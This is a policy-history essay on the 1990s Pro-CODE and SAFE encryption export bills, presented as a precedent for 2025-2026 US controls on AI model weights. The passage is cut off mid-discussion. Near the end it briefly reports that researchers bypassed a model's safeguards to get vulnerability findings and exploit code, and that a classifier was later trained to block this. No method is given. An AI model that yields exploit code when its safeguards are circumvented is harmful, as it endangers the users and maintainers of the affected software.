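# The Pro-CODE and SAFE encryption bills as a precedent for disputes over open-weight AI

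## Encryption export controls and the bills to lift them

Between 1996 and 1999 the US Congress considered two sets of bills that would have lifted most export controls on encryption software. Export controls are legal rules under which certain goods, software or technical information can leave the country, or reach foreigners, only with a government licence or under a stated exception. Senator Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, sponsored the Promotion of Commerce On-Line in the Digital Era Act, known as Pro-CODE. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, sponsored the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, known as SAFE. Neither became law, but in 1999 and 2000 the Clinton administration conceded much of what they would have required. The episode now serves as a precedent in a newer dispute over whether governments can or should restrict AI models that anyone may download.

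### Keys and key length

Encryption uses a mathematical procedure, called an algorithm, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm but lacks the key can still try every possible key. The work this takes depends on the key length, which is the number of bits in the key, and doubles with each added bit. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Compared with a 40-bit key, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 3 followed by 26 zeros times as many.

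Two public trials in 1997 showed how much harder longer keys were to break. *Encryption Technology* (Nunno, 1998), a Congressional Research Service brief, reports that in January a Berkeley graduate student linked 250 computers and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Later that year a volunteer group broke a 56-bit key, but needed thousands of computers and five months. Doing the same to a 128-bit key was infeasible. The House Judiciary Committee's report on Goodlatte's bill, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), cites one researcher's estimate that an inexpensive computer could break a 40-bit scheme in a few seconds and a 128-bit scheme in millions of years. The second figure is far too low. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so at the same speed the search would take more than ten billion billion years. Other things also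 affect a cipher's strength, but both sides in Congress measured it by key length.

### The munitions list, Clipper and key escrow

At the start of 1996, US law classed strong encryption as a munition, and the State Department licensed its export under the Arms Export Control Act. In *Pro-CODE Encryption Legislation*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group, described the department as sharing control over exports with the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and signals-intelligence service. In practice, according to the House Judiciary Committee, the State Department generally allowed the export only of products with keys of 40 bits or fewer, which it treated as civilian goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules for items with both civilian and military uses. Anything stronger needed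 a special licence, with exceptions for banks and for subsidiaries of US companies.

Anyone in the United States could make, sell or use encryption of any strength, but the export limit still affected the home market because most companies did not want to build one product for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else. Burns said in his speech introducing Pro-CODE on 2 May 1996, printed in the Congressional Record (1996), that for this reason companies did not sell the stronger version even where they legally could. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat and co-sponsor, pointed out the same day that some companies did sell it, and that a criminal could buy Lotus Notes with strong encryption in an ordinary software shop and carry the disk abroad in a pocket. The two remarks are not quite consistent, but both men concluded that the controls mostly burdened law-abiding firms.

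The administration's alternative was key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a key, or a way to rebuild it, so that the government can obtain it. Nunno traces the policy to April 1993 and the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting voice calls on new government equipment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury would each hold part of the key. The administration hoped that private industry would adopt the chip voluntarily, but companies refused, objecting most to government agencies holding the keys. In July 1994 the administration offered to let private "trusted third parties" hold them instead, and by the summer of 1996 it was ready to let some organisations hold their own. It also renamed the policy "key recovery", which emphasised the benefit to users who had lost a key.

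On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products for up to two years, after a single government review, if they committed to building key recovery into future products. The licences would run for six months at a time, and the government would renew them only if the company had met agreed milestones. Products that already contained key recovery would face no limit on key length. President Clinton's executive order of 15 November took commercial encryption off the munitions list, put it under the Commerce Department, and gave the Justice Department a say in licensing. The regulations followed on 30 December.

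Software companies disliked the bargain. The House Judiciary Committee recorded their best argument against it, which was that a promise about next year's product cannot change whether a 56-bit product is safe to export. That argument is hard to rebut if the licence was meant to keep a dangerous product from foreigners. The bargain makes more sense if the licence was meant to influence what companies built, which is how Nunno describes the policy.

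### What the bills said

Burns announced Pro-CODE in March 1996 and introduced it in May as S. 1726, with Republican majority leader Bob Dole as a co-sponsor. Burns reintroduced it in February 1997 as S. 377. Goodlatte introduced the SAFE Act in three Congresses, as H.R. 3011 in 1996, the identical H.R. 695 in 1997, and a longer H.R. 850 in 1999. Pro-CODE dealt almost entirely with commerce, while SAFE would also have added new sections to the federal criminal code.

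Both bills would have put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing civilian encryption exports. Pro-CODE, in May 1996, would have taken that authority from the State Department and the NSA. The president had already transferred it to Commerce by the time SAFE (H.R. 695) came up, but SAFE went further than his executive order by giving the Secretary of Commerce "exclusive authority" over everything except products designed or modified for military use. That would have ended the Justice Department's new role in licensing.

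The most important clauses dealt with software that needed no export licence. Burns described his bill as allowing the unrestricted export of mass-market and public-domain programs. The 1997 text of SAFE, which the House Judiciary Committee printed in full, defined both groups without mentioning key length. The first was "generally available" software, meaning software offered "to any person without restriction", free or paid, through any channel, including shops and electronic distribution. The publisher could not have tailored it for particular customers, and buyers had to be able to install it themselves. The second group was software in the public domain, together with any other program that was "generally accessible to the interested public in any form".

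A program that its author had put on a public server for anyone to take would easily have passed the second test, whether or not it was copyrighted. This mattered in 1996 because Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which used 128-bit keys, had already spread across the internet. Nunno notes that the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for several years before dropping the matter. The existing rules also allowed the export of a book containing PGP's specifications but not of the software itself, so in 1998 the American company that had bought Zimmermann's business arranged for a Swiss firm to build its own version from the book.

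SAFE also barred presidents from using emergency powers to reimpose ordinary export controls on the software it exempted. Congress had let the Export Administration Act, the statute behind the EAR, lapse in 1994, and Clinton had kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law meant for national emergencies. The bill left those powers available for genuine sanctions, but without the bar, a president who disliked the new law could have used them to restore the old controls by proclamation.

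For encryption products outside these groups, the bills relied on the foreign-availability argument, which holds that controlling a product is pointless when buyers abroad can get an equivalent from someone else. Under SAFE, the Secretary had to approve hardware exports if a foreign supplier sold a product of comparable security without effective restrictions. Custom software had to be approved for civilian users in a country if the government allowed software of similar capability to go to foreign-controlled banks there, unless there was substantial evidence that someone would divert it to military or terrorist use. Officials had long made exceptions for banks, and this test extended that treatment to other civilian users. Steptoe's *1997 Encryption Legislation* (1997), a law firm's comparison of the bills, shows that S. 377 also adopted the bank test but lacked SAFE's general foreign-availability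 rule for hardware. Burns's second version also required exporters to report a product's encryption capabilities to the Commerce Department within 30 days after export, whereas existing regulations required the same information beforehand.

The licensing operation was small. The Congressional Budget Office, in an estimate the House Judiciary Committee attached to its report, said the Commerce Department would likely spend about $900,000 a year reviewing encryption exports. Under SAFE, that would fall to about $500,000, and most of the remaining work would be on hardware.

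The last version of SAFE, the House of Representatives' *H. R. 850* (1999), extended the exemption to hardware and listed software "distributed through the Internet" as one kind of generally available product. In exchange, it required a technical review of up to 15 days before the first export. The Secretary would check only that the product "works as represented", using information from its maker. But the review also covered public-domain software, so a volunteer would have had to submit a program to the government before posting it online, a step the 1997 text did not require.

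Both sponsors opposed mandatory key escrow. Burns's bill forbade the government to impose it and, according to the Office of Senator Conrad Burns press release *Burns Has "CODE" for E-Commerce Legislation* (1996), also barred the Commerce Department from using export controls to set encryption standards in practice. The 1997 version of SAFE said that no federal or state law could require the lawful holder of a key to hand control of it to someone else, but left open whether the government could withhold an export licence from a company that refused to build in key recovery. The 1999 House of Representatives text closed that gap by forbidding the government to "condition any approval" on a built-in means of access. Every version of SAFE preserved existing police powers to obtain keys or readable text under a warrant or other lawful process.

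Civil-liberties groups welcomed most of this but objected to some provisions. S. 377 would have set up an Information Security Board of federal agencies to exchange information with industry. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Encryption Bills* (1997) that the board would meet in secret and give law enforcement early knowledge of new privacy technology. More contentiously, SAFE would have made it a federal crime to knowingly and wilfully encrypt incriminating information to avoid detection while committing a federal felony, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, or up to ten for a repeat offence.

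Supporters presented the offence as something for the police in a bill that otherwise gave them little. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, said in *Privacy*, its archive of the bills, that a similar clause in a bill by Leahy made it "an extra crime to close the curtains when breaking the law". EFF thought SAFE's version was fairly narrow, but preferred Pro-CODE partly because that bill had no such clause. The House Judiciary Committee then narrowed SAFE's wording further, so that the offence could apply only alongside another federal felony. By 1999 the bill also provided that using encryption could not by itself give the police probable cause for a search. The worry behind these changes was that once encryption was in every browser and telephone, nearly every felony would involve it, and a prosecutor could add the charge almost at will.

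### The Senate hearings of 1996

Pro-CODE had two quiet subcommittee hearings in June 1996 and a third before the full Senate Commerce Committee on 25 July. *Fireworks expected, missed at Senate crypto hearing* (McCullagh, 1996), a journalist's report from the third, quotes a Reuters summary of software companies' argument at the first two that the controls were costing them billions in lost foreign sales. The figures came mainly from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of large American computer makers. When Leahy introduced his own encryption bill on 5 March, he cited the group's estimate that US companies stood to lose $30 billion to $60 billion in revenue, and more than 200,000 jobs, by the year 2000 (Congressional Record, 1996). By May, Burns was mentioning only the $60 billion, and Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington state, described it as sales already lost in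 1995. The figure was a forecast from an interested party, and nobody had measured a loss of that size.

Particular cases and product counts provided better evidence. At a 1994 hearing on the Clipper chip, chaired by Leahy, one computer company reported losing two sales in Western Europe, worth about $80 million together, because it could not export the encryption in its system. In December 1995, a survey by the security firm Trusted Information Systems found 497 foreign encryption products from 28 countries, almost 200 of them stronger than American firms could sell abroad. The number of products is weak evidence of how many people buy them, however, and American companies still held about three quarters of the world market for packaged software.

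Privacy advocates also testified for the bill. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's director, told the subcommittee on 26 June that people online saw strong encryption as the cornerstone of privacy and security (Rotenberg, 1996).

Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, put the opposing case on 25 July 1996. David Banisar, who worked for EPIC, circulated Freeh's written statement the next day (Banisar 1996, *Freeh Testimony 7/25/96*). Freeh accepted that commerce and privacy needed strong encryption, but he objected to encryption that gave the police no means of access. He argued that a warrant for a wiretap or search would be worthless if officers could not read what they collected, and that in a kidnapping they would need to read it at once. He cited Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, whose Soviet handlers had told him to encrypt his computer files, and a suspect in a major drug case who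 had defeated a court-ordered wiretap with a telephone encryption device. These examples showed that the problem existed, but Freeh gave no count of how often it arose. SAFE would later have required the Attorney General to keep such a count.

Senators asked why a clever criminal would use an encryption system to which the government could get the key. Freeh replied in his written statement that he expected most criminals to end up using escrowed products if these became the world standard and did not work with other kinds, because even criminals have to deal with banks and other legitimate organisations. To the claim that strong encryption had already spread too far to control, he answered that strong foreign products existed but were not yet everywhere and had not been built into the operating systems and applications that people abroad used every day. The Justice Department made a related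 argument against SAFE in an April 1997 letter, printed by the House Judiciary Committee, which said that businesses with a serious need for security would not trust a program they had downloaded from an untested source.

All this depended on the world adopting escrow, and on American export controls holding back the alternatives in the meantime. By Banisar's account, when Freeh was asked what would happen if a voluntary system did not catch on, he replied, "At that point, we would look at mandatory controls". He reportedly added that he would want import controls if strong foreign encryption flooded the country. Banisar was an opponent taking notes, so the exact words deserve some caution. The answer bore directly on the argument over Pro-CODE's escrow ban, because the administration called key recovery voluntary and Freeh had apparently told the Senate that it might not stay so.

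Both sides could use *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a report that the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had published in May. In Nunno's summary, the council recommended that no law should bar the making, sale or use of any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government should relax export controls progressively but not abolish them. It considered key escrow unproven and said the government should try it out and discuss it with other countries before promoting it aggressively. The Reuters story overstated this by saying that the council had rejected escrow as unworkable. The council also concluded that the public could debate encryption policy adequately without classified information, which weakened the position of officials who cited secret information as a reason to trust them. It recommended relaxing export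 controls more than the administration had offered but less than Burns was asking for. Gore had already called Pro-CODE "unacceptable" at a press conference on 12 July.

### Model weights and open-weight models

The newer dispute is over model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, which together with the model's design are enough to run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. A hosted model stays on its developer's or a provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Released weights resemble encryption software such as PGP because people can easily copy the files across borders, and no government can recall the copies. Freeh's question of whether foreign equivalents are good enough and common enough to make a national control pointless also applies to weights. The legal setting is partly the same too. The Commerce Department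 office that took over encryption licensing in 1996, then the Bureau of Export Administration and now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), still runs the EAR, which generally exclude software and information released to the public without restriction. Lawyers call this the published exclusion, and it does for published files in general much of what SAFE's public-domain clause would have done for encryption.

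## How the bills stalled and the controls were lifted, 1997 to 2000

Goodlatte introduced H.R. 695, the 1997 version of SAFE, on 12 February 1997. By the end of September five House committees had approved it, but their versions contradicted one another. The House sent it to all five because it dealt with criminal law, foreign trade, the armed forces, intelligence and telecommunications, and each committee could recommend its own wording.

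### Five committees

The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 14 May and kept both the export exemptions and the ban on mandatory key escrow. The International Relations Committee's trade subcommittee widened the exemptions to cover custom software, hardware on general sale and consumer devices with built-in encryption, such as satellite receivers, and backed the bill by 14 votes to 1 on 24 June. Two days later the full committee heard a classified briefing from Louis Freeh of the FBI, William Crowell, the deputy director of the NSA, and William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA). On 22 July the committee's chairman, Benjamin Gilman, proposed letting the president block any export that would endanger national security, which would have restored much of the power the bill took away. His amendment lost, 22 to 13, and the committee approved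 the bill by voice vote. But the roll calls in the committee's report show some wavering, as three of the 14 members who had backed the bill in June voted for the amendment.

On 9 September the House Committee on National Security voted 45 to 1 to replace the export section with one that reversed it. Under the replacement, the president would decide each year how strong a product could be exported without a licence. The Secretary of Defense would have to agree to the export of anything stronger, and no court could review the decisions. One of the committee's objections to the original section, in *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1997* (1997), was that a company could load a common encryption program onto a supercomputer and so oblige the government to allow the machine's export. In June the House had voted 332 to 88 to tighten control of supercomputer exports, and Reinsch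 confirmed that SAFE would undo that vote. However, SAFE forbade the government to require a licence "solely because" a computer contained exempt software, which arguably left in place controls based on the computer's speed.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence replaced the whole bill on 11 September, again by voice vote. Its recommended text, set out in *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997), would have made it illegal after 31 January 2000 to make, sell or import an encryption product for use in the United States unless it gave officials with a court order immediate access to the plaintext, the readable form of a message. The access had to work without the user's knowledge, and a seller who ignored the rule would have faced up to five years in prison. The federal government had never restricted encryption at home, and a bill written to loosen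 controls now contained a stricter one than the administration was asking for. Freeh had called for something similar at a Senate hearing on 3 September. According to Nunno, Gore later said that this was the FBI's view and not a change of policy.

The Commerce Committee met on 24 September. Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, and Thomas Manton, a New York Democrat, proposed a requirement much like the Intelligence Committee's, and lost by 35 votes to 16. Members instead voted 40 to 11 for a centre in the Justice Department where experts would help the police get at encrypted evidence. They also doubled the prison terms for hiding a felony with encryption, then approved the bill 44 to 6. The committee's report includes a letter that Freeh and the heads of two other enforcement agencies sent that day, warning that such a centre would create an "illusion and false sense of security". Their warning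 was reasonable, since no amount of shared expertise would let the police search every possible 128-bit key. But the committee also fairly criticised existing export limits for hurting American companies without giving the police access to anything.

### Why the House never voted

The House Rules Committee decides which text of a bill members debate and which amendments they can offer. Its chairman, Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, had cosponsored SAFE. In a letter of 1 May, he told colleagues that he had withdrawn his support after meeting Defense Department and FBI officials (Seiger, 1997, *High Ranking Reprsentative pulls support of SAFE*). *The Fall of Discontent* (Morrissey, 1997) reported that by the autumn Solomon was refusing to let the bill reach the floor without the Oxley-Manton language.

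Software companies wanted to export freely but could not support a bill that made key recovery compulsory at home. A vote on Solomon's terms could therefore have left them worse off than no vote. Solomon (1998) also said in *America's Police Oppose the SAFE Act (H.R. 695)* that the president would veto the bill as it stood. Goodlatte (1998) reported in *The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act* that the bill by then had 250 cosponsors, about 150 of them Republicans. Those votes would have been enough to pass the bill but not to override a veto, which takes 290 votes if every member is present. A majority can also force a bill to the floor by petition, but members seldom sign one against their own leaders. Cosponsoring a popular bill carries much less political risk, and the votes in the International Relations Committee suggest that some of the support was weak.

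### The Senate turns to McCain and Kerrey

Pro-CODE fared worse than SAFE. In June 1997 John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Secure Public Networks Act, S. 909, with the Democrats Bob Kerrey and Ernest Hollings. It would have allowed companies to export 56-bit encryption products without key recovery under certain conditions, and products of any strength if they included key recovery. Key recovery would have remained voluntary within the United States, but companies that held keys under the bill's rules would have received legal protection. When the committee considered S. 909 that month, Burns tried and failed to replace its text with Pro-CODE's. The committee never took up Pro-CODE separately. According to Morrissey, the administration treated McCain's bill as the most workable one available.

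S. 909 did not get much further. The volunteer group broke its 56-bit key on the day the sponsors introduced the bill, which made the bill's limit look out of date. Industry thought S. 909 gave the police too much, while Freeh told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 9 July that it still allowed strong encryption without key recovery inside the United States. The Commerce Committee had voted to send the bill to the Senate, but Nunno notes that the committee never filed its report.

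### The two coalitions

SAFE drew support from both the left and the right, including the Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Rifle Association and Eagle Forum, a conservative group. The computer industry association CCIA (1997) and 16 other trade bodies urged the Judiciary Committee to pass the bill as written. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, Microsoft and America Online among them, formed a lobby called Americans for Computer Privacy.

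The Justice and Defense Departments, the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the main associations of sheriffs, police chiefs and district attorneys opposed SAFE. Representative Solomon claimed that the software industry had written the bill for itself and that Bill Gates wanted Congress to ignore public safety so he could make more money. Baker and Hintze (1997), in *Rep. Solomon Expresses Strong Opposition to SAFE*, thought this was the first attempt to tie encryption exports to campaign money.

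The police organisations said they wanted no new powers. They argued that a judge who approves a wiretap has already weighed privacy against the needs of the case, and that unbreakable encryption would make the wiretap useless however well justified it was. SAFE's supporters answered that American police and federal agents ran only about 1,100 wiretaps a year. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence replied that those wiretaps had caught traffickers, kidnappers, terrorists and spies. It cited a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels, which the FBI broke up with the help of court-approved surveillance while the plotters were mixing explosives. The committee did not say that the plotters had used encryption, so the case shows that wiretaps were useful but not how often encryption defeated them. It also cited a laptop seized in Manila, with encrypted files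 about a plan to blow up 11 American airliners. The laptop is a better example of terrorists using encryption, but the committee knew what the files were about, which suggests that investigators had read them.

The NSA had a stronger argument. Its director, Kenneth Minihan, said that much important intelligence came from unencrypted sources and would probably become encrypted if the government relaxed export controls. Most foreign officials and soldiers, like most people, use whatever comes with their equipment, and Freeh had already pointed out that everyday software did not include strong foreign encryption. As long as American companies, which sold most of that software, could not include strong encryption in exported copies either, much traffic would stay readable. On this view, the controls were worth keeping even though some strong encryption got past them, because they delayed strong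 encryption becoming the default.

Outsiders could not check how much intelligence was at stake, because the evidence was secret. The intelligence argument also did little to support key recovery, because foreign governments had no reason to buy products whose keys Washington could obtain. The controls also gave foreign suppliers a reason to offer those governments something better.

### McCain changes sides

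Goodlatte tried again on 25 February 1999 with H.R. 850, which gained 257 cosponsors. The same five committees approved it by 23 July and split much as before. Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations kept the export relief, although Commerce also made it a crime to disobey a court order to decrypt. Intelligence and Armed Services (formerly National Security) gave the president more power to restrict exports. Curt Weldon, the Pennsylvania Republican behind the Armed Services amendment, wanted to hold a classified briefing on the House floor before any vote, according to a mailing-list post by McCullagh (1999).

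Solomon had left Congress, and David Dreier of California now chaired the Rules Committee. Gregson's *Encryption Bill Headed to Full House* reported that the House might vote in September. But the bill still had powerful opponents. J. Dennis Hastert, now Speaker, had signed a dissent in 1997 because the Commerce Committee rejected the Oxley-Manton amendment.

The larger change came in the Senate, where the administration lost McCain, the sponsor of the bill it preferred. On 14 April he joined Burns, Leahy and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, in introducing the PROTECT Act, S. 798. The bill would immediately raise the limit for general exports to 64 bits and allow stronger products to go to listed companies and other "legitimate and responsible entities". By 1 January 2002 it would lift export controls on products using the government's planned new cipher, which had a 128-bit key. It would also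 bar domestic controls. McCain's committee approved it on 23 June. PROTECT offered exporters less than SAFE did, but the Defense and Justice Departments opposed both bills.

### The retreat

The administration had already begun to make concessions. Gore announced the first large one on 16 September 1998, at the briefing recorded in the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998). After one review, companies could export 56-bit encryption products without key recovery to everyone outside seven countries that Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. They could also export stronger products to particular users, including American subsidiaries, insurers, health-care providers and online merchants. The rules for these changes followed in December.

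By then 56 bits no longer gave much protection. In July 1998 the EFF had shown a purpose-built machine, costing less than $250,000, that found a 56-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own cipher, in under three days. Two months later Gore announced that the administration was freeing 56-bit encryption. In January 1999 the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 personal computers on the internet, found a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Nunno conflates the two demonstrations, but only the first came before Gore's announcement.

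The White House went much further on 16 September 1999. Under the policy in *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999), companies would be allowed to export products of any key length after a technical review, without key recovery. Attorney General Janet Reno, who had warned Congress about commercial encryption as recently as July, and Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre both appeared at the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999).

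In return, the president offered law enforcement a bill, the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act. Clinton (1999) explained in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* that, under the bill, companies that stored customers' keys could disclose them to the government in narrow circumstances, such as under a search warrant. The bill would also have let prosecutors keep decryption methods secret in court and authorised $80 million over four years for an FBI technical centre. Nobody introduced it in that Congress, so law enforcement got nothing from the bill meant to make up for the loss of key recovery.

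BXA issued the export rule on 14 January 2000. It gave most exporters what SAFE had promised them, but on different legal terms.

| Subject | SAFE | Rule of January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market products | Free at any key length; the 1999 text added a review of up to 15 days | Free at any key length after one review |
| Test for "mass-market" | Offered to any person without restriction | BXA judges from functions, sales volume and distribution |
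| Published software | Free in any form in 1997; subject to review in 1999 | Source code free on notice to the government, if nobody has to pay a royalty to use it |
| Sales to foreign governments | No special limit on exempt products | Some still need a licence |
| Reports after export | None in the 1997 text | Exporters report where products go |
| Terrorist-list states | Sanctions laws still apply | Seven countries excluded |
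| Key recovery | No government mandate | No longer an export condition, but no ban on a future mandate |
| Encryption used in a crime | New federal offence | No new offence |
| Legal force | Statute | Regulation |

The rule was more lenient toward published source code than the last version of SAFE, because it required only notice, not a review. BXA had left public source code out of an earlier draft and added it after industry and privacy groups complained. The computer industry was satisfied, but the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and EPIC still wanted a statute, because a later administration could reverse a regulation and because they found the remaining rules too cumbersome for individuals.

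### Why the administration gave way

In the spring of 1998 William Daley, the Secretary of Commerce, said that the encryption policy was right but that its implementation had failed. Reinsch said later that the administration was no longer looking for a legislative solution. Both statements came after SAFE had stalled and more than a year before the final retreat, so they show doubts about the existing approach but not a decision to abandon it. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, September 1999) placed the new policy in the context of "sweeping social, economic and technological developments", a phrase too general to identify a cause.

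Key recovery had failed to win the foreign support it needed. Unless other countries adopted it too, buyers would choose products without it. In the spring of 1997 David Aaron, the US envoy on encryption, had told Solomon that many industrial countries already had safeguards and that the rest were waiting for Washington. But that year's guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, neither endorsed nor rejected government access to keys. The European Commission expressed strong reservations in October. Canada, Finland, France, Germany and Taiwan later relaxed or dropped their own key-recovery rules. Freeh had hoped in 1996 that escrowed products would become the world standard, but the administration had no way to achieve this without allies.

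Foreign competition grew over the same years. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, compared with 656 from 29 countries in a 1997 survey by Trusted Information Systems. The researchers classed at least 167 of the products as strong and found more than 500 companies making or distributing encryption products abroad. These figures made it harder to claim that controls kept strong encryption out of reach, but they count products, not users, so they do not refute the NSA's point about defaults. Foreign products were also available well before 1999, so they are a poor explanation for the timing of the policy change.

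The DES machine made a 56-bit ceiling hard to defend to anyone who needed real security, but it doesn't by itself explain why the controls were lifted, because the government could have raised the ceiling and kept key recovery. Litigation probably mattered most for published code. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to publish encryption source code, and the government asked the court to reconsider. The exemption for public source code addressed much of what plaintiffs like Bernstein objected to. The government may have wanted to avoid further defeats, but it had won similar cases elsewhere, and the ruling gave it little reason to lift controls on ordinary commercial products.

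The presidential election is a plausible motive, but there is less evidence for it. Gore, who had announced the 1996 and 1998 policies, was running for president and was in Silicon Valley around the time of the 1999 announcement. These facts show an incentive to lift the controls, but they don't show that the election influenced the decision.

Nunno wrote in 2001 of "debate and legislation that led to modifications" in encryption policy, but cited no official who gave the bills as a reason. The number of House cosponsors rose only from 250 to 257, so it cannot explain why the administration held out in 1997 and gave way in 1999. McCain's change of side and the new chairman at the Rules Committee are more plausible explanations. The administration made its announcement in the month when the House might have voted, and neither bill advanced again. The rule also resembled H.R. 850 in pairing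 a mass-market category with a single review, but BXA had used one-time reviews since 1996 and may not have copied the idea from Congress.

Passing the House would not have been enough to make SAFE law, because opponents in the Senate could have filibustered and Clinton had threatened a veto. But a veto would have set the president against the computer industry and a majority of the House during Gore's campaign. By conceding first, the administration avoided having to decide whether to veto the bill and kept the power to write the rules.

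## US controls on AI models and the dispute over open weights, 2025 to 2026

The Clinton administration loosened export controls on encryption through regulation rather than legislation, so the Commerce Department kept its broad powers to write export rules for other kinds of software. In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used those powers to control exports of AI model weights for the first time.

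### The AI diffusion rule

Most of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* dealt with advanced chips, but it also added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the EAR's list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in certain allied countries. The threshold was rather like key length in the 1990s, a number officials could check in place of the danger they were worried about.

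The entry kept the exclusion for published material, so it did not cover open weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, BIS explained that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". BIS also exempted closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. This exemption was in effect a version of the foreign-availability argument, because each stronger open release, from any country, would have exempted more closed models.

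The essay calls the rule largely symbolic because of these exclusions. That is fair for open weights, but the rule would still have required a company to get a licence before privately giving its best weights to a foreign customer.

BIS gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, under President Trump, it announced that it was rescinding the rule. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the result as a "non-enforcement policy" in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Whether the rule was rescinded or just not enforced, no developer ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091.

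### One file under four sets of rules

In 1997, a programmer in the United States needed an export licence to post encryption source code on a public website for anyone to download free of charge. The rules of December 1996 exempted most other published software but not encryption software, and they treated posting it online as an export unless the site took steps to block downloads from abroad. Under the rule of January 2000, the programmer could post the code immediately, as long as nobody had to pay a royalty to use it, and had only to send the government the web address or a copy.

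Now suppose the file contains the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the 2025 rule had taken effect, the programmer could have posted the weights online without a licence or notice, because posting them would have counted as publication. Sending the file privately to a friend in Brazil would have required a licence, even if the friend could have downloaded it from the website a day later.

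Today the programmer can also post the weights without a licence or notice. BIS does not enforce 4E091, and the published exclusion covers weights as it does most other files. The exclusion mainly requires that people be free to pass the file on, so it might not cover weights posted under terms that forbid redistribution. Posting weights in 2026 therefore involves fewer formalities than posting encryption code did in 2000.

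Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, go further, describing an "absence of any U.S. legal tools for regulating published weights". This is a fair description of export licensing but slightly too strong overall, since Washington can still sanction a foreign developer or stop its own agencies from using a model.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

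The US government's first export order against a named AI model concerned hosted models, not open-weight ones. On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter on 12 June. The government uses such letters to notify a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

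The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. This requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not foreigners with permanent US residence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests. Anthropic said the filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

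Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing and to quickly report serious new ways to bypass its safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to such commitments. Like Gore's 1996 bargain, the arrangement depended partly on promises about future products.

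Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed little new. In its tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. If so, cutting off foreigners' access to Fable did not deny them those particular abilities. But Anthropic ran the tests in its own defence, and they covered only what Amazon had reported. Officials may have worried more about what the next bypass would let users do.

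Foreign developers saw a selling point in the shutdown. Lawfare, a national-security law site, reported that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that let any business download it and run it on its own machines. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare presented both releases as responses to the order. The order may have influenced their timing and marketing, but Z.ai could not have built its model in a day.

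### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds for the June letter. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now the main statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was an EAR rule about items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order also covered Canadians and Germans.

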